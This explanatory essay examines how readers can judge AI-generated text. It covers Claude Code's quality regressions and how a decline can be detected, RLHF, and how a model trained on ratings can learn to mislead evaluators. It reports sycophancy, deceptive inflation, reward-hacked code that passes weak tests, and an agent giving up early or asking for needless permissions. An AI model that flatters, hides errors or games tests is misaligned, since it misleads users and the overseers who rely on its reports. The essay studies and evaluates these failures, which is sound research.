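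An invented example shows why the early complaints were hard to interpret. Suppose people complain about 5% of normal answers and 30% of answers from the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall complaint rate rises from 5% to 5.2%, which a company would take for noise. If 16% are misdirected, it rises to 9%. A company might also reasonably discount a modest rise, because people judge even unchanged models more harshly over time.

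The users who suffered most had strong evidence of the problem from their own experience. Once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic wrote on its status page that the problem affected "a small percentage" of requests (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). It later reported that about 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Both can be true, because a person who sends many requests has many chances to encounter a rare fault.

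Anthropic's own tests, which ran throughout, did not detect the decline that users were describing. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss it. The test results also varied too much from run to run. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three bugs produced different symptoms in different places. The September 12 entry in Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

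The 2026 investigation ran into similar difficulties. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different version from the public one, and even when they tested the public version, an unrelated change to the display hid the memory bug in most sessions. The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of testing. One test showed a 3% drop only after engineers removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

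The reduction in reasoning was different because the company made it deliberately. Its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" but much faster answers, and a notice in the tool explained the change. Users who then reported that the tool seemed less intelligent may have been responding partly to the notice. But they apparently cared more about the loss than the company had expected, and it restored the old setting after a month.

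*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints nine days before the company published its explanation. Some users told the company they felt "gaslit", according to Fortune (2026), and several said they had canceled their subscriptions. Users could not settle the dispute themselves because they had no copy of the earlier system to compare with the current one.

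Both explanations come from the company that made the mistakes, and outsiders can't confirm that the lists of causes are complete. They also cover only declines that somebody noticed. If Anthropic or another developer made a change that slightly lowered accuracy without causing visible oddities, users might never have complained, and so nobody would have written a report.

### When someone had kept records

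Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, used logs from more than 6,800 coding sessions to argue that Claude Code had become less effective since about February 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. An automatic check her team used recorded each time the tool gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for permission it did not need. These events rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

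This count is much better evidence than a feeling that answers have got worse, because the records of old sessions stayed the same while opinions about them could change. But it shows a decline only if the same check was already running in the same form and people were giving the tool similar work. It also can't identify the cause. A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but replied that one of the changes it discussed had only hidden the model's reasoning from the screen and had not affected the reasoning itself. The earliest harmful change that Anthropic later acknowledged was on March 4, which fits the rise in the count but not a decline from February.

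A developer can run a cleaner comparison by putting the same questions to the old and new versions of a model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every question that both versions get right or both get wrong. Among the remaining questions, let *b* be the number that only the old version answered correctly and *c* the number that only the new version did. If the new version is equally good, each of these questions is as likely to fall in one group as in the other, so

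*b* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

should be close to one half. A share well above one half is evidence that the model has got worse.

In one experiment, researchers stored part of a small model's working memory less precisely, which lowers the cost of running it. Its accuracy on about 25,000 questions fell from 42.4% to 41.7%, although it improved slightly on one set of questions. The overall fall is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions differed on about 2,280 questions, and the reported percentages imply that the change turned roughly 1,240 right answers wrong and 1,040 wrong answers right. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 trials. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would have more than doubled the margin of error.

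Kübler and colleagues report that their method lets them confidently attribute drops as small as 0.3 points to real degradation. This claim seems a little strong given the example behind it, a larger model whose score fell by 0.29 points. The main test gave a p-value of 0.025, but they flag a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. This rule could in theory raise the false alarm rate to 15%, though the rate was lower in their simulations.

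In the same experiments, the researchers ran an unchanged model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changes that should have made no difference, such as different hardware, altered up to 2.8% of answers in this way. Tiny rounding errors in the calculations cause these differences. A user who repeats last month's question and gets a worse answer therefore has little evidence that the model has degraded.

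Reusing the questions makes small declines much easier to detect. Telling a 5% error rate from one of 5.25% took about 96,000 claims from each month when the claims were different. If both versions were asked the same questions and only 1.3% of the answers changed, about 13,000 questions would be enough. A chatbot user could save a few questions and answers and ask the questions again later, although she would detect only larger declines. The manager can't do this with her briefing, because every issue contains new claims. Both would still need to know which answers were right, since comparing old and new text shows only that something has changed.

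## What happens when text is tuned to please readers who cannot check it

Checking whether answers are right is slow and expensive, so publishers and AI developers often ask readers to rate them instead. These ratings give writers a reason to improve mainly the parts of their work that readers can judge.

Suppose a writer has ten hours to spend on a report, and each hour adds one point of either polish or accuracy. Her readers can't check the facts, so their ratings depend mostly on polish, while the report's real value to them depends mostly on accuracy:

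rating = 0.8 × polish + 0.2 × accuracy

value = 0.2 × polish + 0.8 × accuracy

| Hours on polish | Hours on accuracy | Rating | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Each hour she moves from accuracy to polish raises the rating by 0.6 points and lowers the value by the same amount. If she wants the highest rating, she will spend all ten hours on polish and produce a report with a rating of 8 and a value of 2. She might end up there without being dishonest, just by repeating whatever earned her better ratings last time.

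The same ratings may have been reliable before anyone tried to raise them. Suppose writers ignore ratings, always split their time evenly and differ only in how long they work. A twelve-hour report then has a rating and a value of 6, and an eight-hour report has a rating and a value of 4. A researcher would find that these writers' ratings tracked value perfectly, but would be wrong to expect this to continue once the writers' pay depended on ratings. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people make it their target.

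The writer spends no time on accuracy only because every hour in the example is equally productive. If polish and accuracy grow with the square root of the hours instead, so that each hour adds less than the one before, she will still spend about 35 minutes on accuracy. The report will then have 47% of the value it could have had.

### Paying for the part that shows

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this problem in employment. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of what the tests covered.

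In their model, a worker divides her attention among several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. A reward for a measured task makes her do more of it, but may also draw her away from the others. If she still does some of each, the employer should reward the measured task only if this is positive:

value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × amount displaced)

When readers can judge a report's polish but can't check its accuracy, rewarding polish may lead the writer to spend less time on accuracy. If an extra hour of polish is worth 0.2 and an extra hour of accuracy work is worth 0.8, the reward does more harm than good when each extra hour of polish takes more than a quarter of an hour from accuracy. But rewarding polish can also improve accuracy, because a writer who tries to sharpen a vague sentence may have to look up what happened.

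Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer could measure part of the work well. For example, a homeowner might not offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, because the builder would then take less care over details. A fixed wage works in the model because people are willing to do some work without a bonus, and will divide it among tasks as their employer asks. They suggest that similar reasoning can explain why a publication might pay a freelancer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage.

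They also find that employers should give easy-to-measure tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A publisher could, for example, pay a copy-editor by the page and a fact-checker a salary.

### When careful writers leave the market

Ratings can change how a writer works, and buyers' inability to judge quality can change which writers stay in business. Suppose half the reports on sale are careful ones worth €1,000 to a buyer, and half are careless ones worth €400. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average, €700. If a careful report costs €800 to write, careful writers will stop selling, and buyers who realize this will pay only €400. Careful reports are then no longer sold, even though buyers would have paid more than €800 for a report they knew was careful.

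George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars as his example. In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann used the related idea of *contract failure*, in which a seller can profit by delivering less than it promised because customers can't evaluate what they receive. Hansmann argued that this helps explain why non-profits are common in some fields. The people who control a non-profit can't pay its profits to themselves, so they gain less by cheating. But they may still want readers, donations and good ratings, so a non-profit publisher can also neglect accuracy.

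Reputation helps only if someone exposes the mistakes. Suppose the writer loses 3 rating points for each hour she takes from accuracy if the errors are later exposed. An hour spent on accuracy is then worth 0.2 points plus 3 times the chance of exposure, while an hour on polish is still worth 0.8. She should switch to accuracy once the chance of exposure is above 20%. The chance is probably higher than that if she writes about port delays for shipping brokers, but probably not if she writes about the Hanseatic League for general readers.

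Liability can raise the penalty for an exposed mistake. If the penalty is 12 points instead of 3, a 5% chance of exposure is enough to make accuracy worthwhile. But to hold a writer liable, a client has to discover the mistake, prove it and show that it caused a loss. Writers who fear being sued may also hedge every sentence instead of checking the facts.

Professional norms can keep writers accurate even when no one would catch them, as when a translator would be ashamed to invent a clause. These norms make a fixed wage more workable, because the writer already wants to be accurate. They are less secure when pay depends on ratings, because writers who uphold them earn less and, like the sellers of careful reports, may leave.

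### How RLHF works

AI developers can build readers' approval into the text itself. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that score well on a model of human ratings. A common version has four steps:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to the same requests, and people choose the answer they prefer in each pair.
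3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step repeats many times, without a person reading each answer.

The reward model usually relates scores to choices as the Bradley–Terry model does:

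P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If people choose A 73% of the time, for example, the reward model should score A one point higher than B.

The reward model learns about accuracy only through its effect on people's choices. If raters overlook errors in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues' raters did, the model may give high scores to errors that are stated assertively. If raters' standards drift while developers collect the choices, the training data will also be inconsistent.

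Training can go wrong in two ways. The language model may learn to produce text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, such as barely readable summaries. Developers can spot this by reading a few examples. The language model may also learn to produce text that people wrongly approve of. Reading examples may then reassure the developers, because they can make the same mistake.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

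*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when raters can't see everything the AI system did. One example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant left her computer alone or hid a failed installation. If she tends to assume nothing went wrong, training will reward the assistant for hiding errors.

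The same can happen with text. Suppose an AI system could write any of these three summaries, and the rater hasn't seen the original report. The values are invented.

| Summary | Real value | Value as the rater judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Short and honest | 8 | 5 |
| Honest, with a page of working to show how careful it is | 7 | 7 |
| Smooth, with a gap in the evidence hidden | 3 | 8 |

Training on the rater's judgement favors the smooth summary. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the system gets a higher rating by making her overestimate its work more. If the system could not hide the gap, training would favor the summary with the extra page, although the short one would be better for the reader. They call this *overjustification*, in which the system gives up some real value to make a better impression. The rater does judge the work more accurately, because she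 no longer underestimates it.

They prove that at least one of these must happen unless the behavior that looks best is also among the best in reality. The main idea is short. Compare the system that really is best with the one that looks best. The system that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower real value, so the gap between the two is larger. On average,

apparent value − real value = overestimation − underestimation

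so the gap can grow only if raters overestimate the system more, underestimate it less, or both. The proof doesn't require the system to intend to deceive anyone.

The theory assumes unlimited feedback from a rater who judges sensibly given what she believes. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect real raters to do no better. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly, because she would know how often an installation has failed when the screen shows no errors, and would lower her ratings accordingly. Readers of polished text rarely have the same kind of knowledge, which they would need to adjust their own judgments.

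Developers could also correct for what raters can't see, but they would have to know what raters believe about it. Sometimes this correction recovers what the raters really want, but in other cases no amount of feedback is enough.

### Readers with three minutes

Raters who have the source text may still lack the time to check an answer against it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested 35 paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each task had a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. The evaluators had the passage, but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

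The model was a version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages and one that had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena. Evaluators judged its answers to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

| Measure | Reward model for this task | Reward model from Chatbot Arena |
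|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| False acceptance rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% |
| Evaluators' overall error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% |
| Evaluators' overall error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| Rise in the share of answers approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |

The answers became hardly any more correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only from questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so that the rates would be comparable.

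With the reward model for this task, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Their errors rose by more than their approvals, so if the model's correctness stayed the same, they rejected more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

The evaluators' comments suggest why wrong answers became more convincing. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other or used irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer partly because of the model's made-up statistics. Training therefore removed some of the few signs of error that readers can spot without checking the source.

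Wen and colleagues found a similar effect with computer programs. They trained a model to write programs and rewarded it only for passing the two simplest tests in a larger set. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterward. After training, its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests the students wrote.

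When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct work, it misled evaluators far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the harm. That comparison used 160 of the 250 questions. The model's arguments about passages left many evaluators unsure, because the researchers had not rewarded it for explaining itself well.

### A dispute over the training

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that mistakes in the training code could explain much of this result. They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, or pieces of words, although the average passage had about 5,000. Another language model classified between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model was not given any of the story text.

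The model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the resulting model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It could still get a higher reward by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original training it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

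Their results don't quite support their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy in their simulation. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the pattern did not return, so some of the other changes must have mattered too. Accuracy that stays flat while reward rises would also be worrying, because the answers could be getting more persuasive without getting better.

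The critique has other gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether their corrected model would mislead people. They also did not retrain with the reward model for this task. They looked only briefly at the programming experiment, where the code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limits were intentional. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article is a realistic stand-in. They added that many companies shorten text during training for lack of computing power. They also said they never instructed the model to deceive people during training.

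This answers part of the criticism. A rater who never opens the source is realistic, and an appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which do not include the passage. But the paper doesn't mention that the stories were cut short in training. It also describes its method as standard RLHF, although a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally withhold the information needed to find them.

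The human results are still valid measurements: evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, even with the passage on the screen. The experiment therefore shows that text tuned against a judge that can't see the source can also mislead readers who can see it but have little time. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that any such effect is as large as 24 percentage points. Chandna and colleagues do accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

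Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, argue more broadly in *Position* (2026) that many studies of human-like misbehavior in AI systems need stronger evidence before they can support important safety decisions.

### An update that flattered its users

A clearer case from ordinary use came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This eagerness to please is usually called *sycophancy*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

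OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favor agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

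An invented example shows how a useful signal could make a model more flattering. Suppose the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer, while users' feedback adds 4. If feedback makes up 10% of the total reward, flattery lowers the reward by 2.3 points (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 4). If it makes up half, flattery raises the reward by 0.5 points. Flattery starts to raise the reward when feedback makes up more than about 43% of it, so a developer who had tried feedback only at a low weight would have seen no problem.

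OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the training. The company gave the new version to a small group of users, and they seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

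Readers who can't check an answer find it especially hard to guard against flattery, because they tend to trust a source that agrees with them. But when a chatbot agrees in order to please them, its agreement is no evidence that they are right.

The case is evidence that developers can make a widely used product worse by following users' approval. It provides no direct evidence about accuracy, because OpenAI didn't publish figures on whether the update made more factual mistakes. The explanation also comes from OpenAI itself. The flattery was obvious enough for the company to act within days, but a model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use.

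### Does more persuasive text have to be less accurate?

Persuasiveness and accuracy can improve together. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected training, accuracy rose by 23 points because the model could find the right answer and the reward model could identify a good argument for it. Giving the reward model the full story is like raising the weight of accuracy in the writer's rating. Once that weight is above 0.5, a writer who wants the highest rating will spend all ten hours on accuracy.

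Being right can also make an argument more persuasive. Jones and colleagues' chatbot won more of its first disagreements with students when it defended the truth (88%) than when it defended a falsehood (54%). A system tuned to win such arguments would therefore win most often by defending the right answer whenever it knew it. Citations protect readers less, since Search Arena's voters tended to favor irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

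The danger is greatest when the system can't determine the answer. If it guesses between two answers and is right half the time, the same percentages imply that it would still win about 71% of its disagreements, whereas it would win none by responding that it can't tell. Hosking and colleagues' raters also marked answers down more for refusals than for factual errors. Tuning a system to please such readers would train it to guess confidently, even when readers would be better off knowing that the answer was uncertain.

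## Methods that help readers judge

The manager would need information that isn't on the page to notice what summary C of the warehouse report left out. A critic could point out the fault, an opponent could argue against the summary, other people could tell her whether its author is any good, or the author could admit to being unsure. Researchers have tested each of these methods, though the readers in their experiments were often in a better position to judge than she is.

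### Critiques

A critique shows a reader where to look. If someone says the summary leaves out whether the site is still available, the manager can check the report in a minute.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to write critiques. Paid labelers looked for faults in summaries of long texts, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques. They could open the text but were told to read only as much as they needed. Some summaries were deliberately misleading. Their writers had hidden a flaw in each one, and later checked whether the labelers had found it and whether the labelers' other criticisms were fair.

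| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Labelers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Across all the summaries, the critiques helped most with missing content, the kind of flaw in summary C.

The last row of the table shows the share of criticisms that were invalid, and their number can rise even if that share stays the same. The figures imply that labelers made about 0.23 invalid criticisms per summary without help and 0.39 with it, a rise of about 70%. All these summaries had a real flaw, but false alarms do the most harm when the text is sound. On ordinary summaries written by the model, the critiques raised the share in which labelers found fault from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9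 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues checked the validity of criticisms only for the misleading summaries, so some of that drop may have been undeserved.

Later studies confirm that AI critics raise many false alarms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), critiques by models contained far more invented problems and trivial complaints than critiques by people. A person working with a model produced fewer of both than the model alone, and caught considerably more of the real problems than a person without help.

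In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed claims that each had a known flaw. One of the researchers read a sample of 100 reviews and judged that 44 identified the flaw and the other 56 objected to something else. If a critic objects to everything, readers learn nothing from the fact that it objected, so they have to examine the objection itself.

A reader can't rely much on an AI critic's severity labels to tell which objections matter. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one AI model reviewed another's work and labeled 70.0% of its correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 54.7% of its false ones. By Bayes' rule, such a label multiplies the odds that a finding is real by only 1.28. If half of all findings are real, the label raises the chance from 50% to 56%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the study counted some real defects as false alarms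 when they predated the work under review.

Critiques are most useful to a reader who has the source but lacks the time to check the text against it. If she doesn't have the source or can't understand it, she can't check the critique either.

### Debate before a judge who has not read the source

A reader who cannot check a text could ask an adviser who has read the source, but the adviser may be wrong or dishonest. Jones and colleagues found that when people were unsure of an answer, a chatbot persuaded them about equally well of truths and falsehoods. It was less persuasive when arguing for falsehoods only if people were already confident of the truth.

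In a *debate*, two advisers who know the source argue for different answers, and a judge who doesn't know it picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. The judge learns whether a claim survives an opponent who wants to discredit it. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the opponent can discredit 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If the claim survives, the chance that it is true rises from 50% to 75% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). If the opponent can discredit only 20% of false claims and still 10% of true ones, the chance rises to just 53%.

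The first tests with people were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations that supported each answer, and some saw the story, the quotations and an argument for each answer. The quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing. Each writer had argued without seeing the opposing argument, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals, which didn't help either.

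Two later studies used questions from the same collection and found large benefits from debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many from a university debating team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models. Both compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

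| Study | Judges' access to the story | Compared with | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, arguments only | 90 seconds | Quotations alone | 73% | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations alone | 75% | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | Only what debaters quoted | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Only what debaters quoted | One adviser | 78% | 88% |

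(The first row covers the half of the questions for which the wrong answer was tempting by both of the researchers' criteria.)

Much of the conflict comes from what each study compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim the story and did fairly well without any arguments. Khan and colleagues' judges were right only 60% of the time with just the question and the two answers, so they had much more to gain. A single adviser is also a weak comparison, since human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived Michael and colleagues' judges 40% of the time. Neither of the later studies gave judges a fair selection of quotations without arguments, the condition in which Parrish and colleagues' judges did best. So debate seems much safer than trusting one unreliable adviser, but these studies don't show that it works better than a few well-chosen extracts.

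In both of the later studies, software marked quotations that matched the story word for word. Khan and colleagues consider this essential, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Unlike the debaters, the single advisers had no opponent, though they could also use marked quotations and, in Michael and colleagues' study, quoted slightly more per round. In 52% of the wrong verdicts reached with a single human adviser, the adviser hid the key evidence and the judge failed to draw it out.

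Being able to question the debaters seems to matter less. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges could write to the debaters after every round. Khan and colleagues compared judges who could do this with judges who read a finished transcript, and found both groups equally accurate.

The debaters' skill probably matters more. Michael and colleagues also replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, a 2023 language model that quoted little and repeated itself. Judges were then right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing one adviser. Khan and colleagues used a later version and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. In their tests with AI judges, choosing drafts this way made verdicts more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Tuning text to win approval may therefore do less harm when an opponent is tuned to expose the text's flaws.

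### Debate about facts and detective stories

The newest experiments show smaller benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after they heard a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard one adviser. People with skeptical views benefited less.

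Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few know about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in a group that had a single adviser instead did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after). However, the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, and it finished only nine points higher. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real gain.

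An accuracy of 57.6% is far below the 84% and 88% in the story experiments. This may be partly because the debaters in this study had no hidden passage to quote, but the subjects, judges and debaters were also different.

Debate can also reward style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to bias how people read the rest. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the same devices may have less effect in an ordinary debate.

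Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but they used only four stories and never changed the order within each, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may simply have been easier. If the two orders had about the same number of judgments, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, hardly better than guessing.

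Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better judges may be more likely to mention such evidence, so this doesn't prove that telling judges to look for it would help.

### Lateral reading

Fact-checkers often judge a website by opening new tabs soon after they arrive and finding out what others say about whoever is behind it. This is called *lateral reading*. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described the habit after watching 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess unfamiliar sites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers reached sounder conclusions in much less time.

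Schools can teach students to evaluate online sources. In a trial that Wineburg, McGrew and others published in 2022, teachers in one American school district gave six 50-minute lessons on this skill. The 271 students who took them improved significantly more than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so differences between teachers may account for part of the gain.

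Lateral reading gives readers some of the evidence that Goldman recommended to novices, such as a source's interests and its standing among people who know the field. It is less useful for judging a particular claim, because a respected publisher can still get a figure wrong. It also fails when other pages have copied the same error, because a reader who mistakes them for independent confirmation becomes more confident in it. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them, especially when the search turned up unreliable sites.

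A chatbot's answer may give the reader nothing to look up. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. ChatGPT sometimes gave no references, and both it and Perplexity listed sources that their answers never referred to. A reader could look up the publishers on such a list without learning where any one claim came from.

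### Stated uncertainty

Writers can also say how sure they are, which strongly affects whether readers rely on their answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 92% of answers that began "I'm completely sure it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages listed are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 ratings for each phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

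Whether an AI system helps readers by expressing doubt depends on which answers it marks as doubtful. Suppose a reader accepts 92% of the system's confident answers and 4% of its doubtful ones.

| When the system expresses doubt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 92% | 92% |
| On a random half of its answers | 48% | 48% |
| On 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones | 74% | 22% |

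Random doubt nearly halves the false acceptance rate, but only because the reader rejects more answers, both right and wrong. It doesn't make her better at telling them apart. She does get better at this in the last row, where doubt indicates that an answer is more likely to be wrong.

Random doubt can look like better judgment in an experiment. If 80% of the answers are wrong, random doubt raises the share of correct decisions from 25% to 51%, because distrusting an answer is usually right. With a system that is usually right, the same doubt would make decisions worse.

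In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how expressions of uncertainty affect people's reliance on AI answers. They had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer wrong answers, perhaps partly because they trusted the engine less, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

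In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues directly measured how well people could distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. People improved when the model's explanations were changed to match its internal confidence. By contrast, when Li and Aral tested confidence highlighting in search results, it lowered trust whether the confidence shown was high or low.

The method depends on the system being able to detect at least some of its errors. A model that misread the warehouse report with high confidence would produce a summary with no expression of doubt. Developers who tune systems on ratings also have a reason to leave out such expressions.

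### What the methods cost, and who has to run them

A reader who has been taught lateral reading can do it alone in a minute or two with only a browser. Checking a few claims at random is just as easy to do alone if the reader has the source.

Stated uncertainty takes readers no time to use, but they can't make it informative themselves. A developer has to compare the system's expressions of doubt with thousands of answers that someone has checked, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. Anchor essays and unchanged reference models also need an organization to maintain them.

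Anyone can ask a second chatbot for critiques, but checking them takes longer than requesting them. At two minutes each, the manager would need 16 minutes to check eight critiques. She could save time by asking the chatbot to quote the passage behind each objection and then searching the report for each quotation, which would at least expose any that were invented. Only an organization with a set of texts with known faults can measure how often a critic misses real problems or reports false ones.

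Debate is the most demanding of these methods. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, which takes about four minutes to read and settles one question. If a one-page summary makes 20 claims, reading a debate on each would take the manager 80 minutes, and she might as well read the report. Debate also needs two capable opponents and software to verify their quotations, so it suits an institution with an important dispute to settle.

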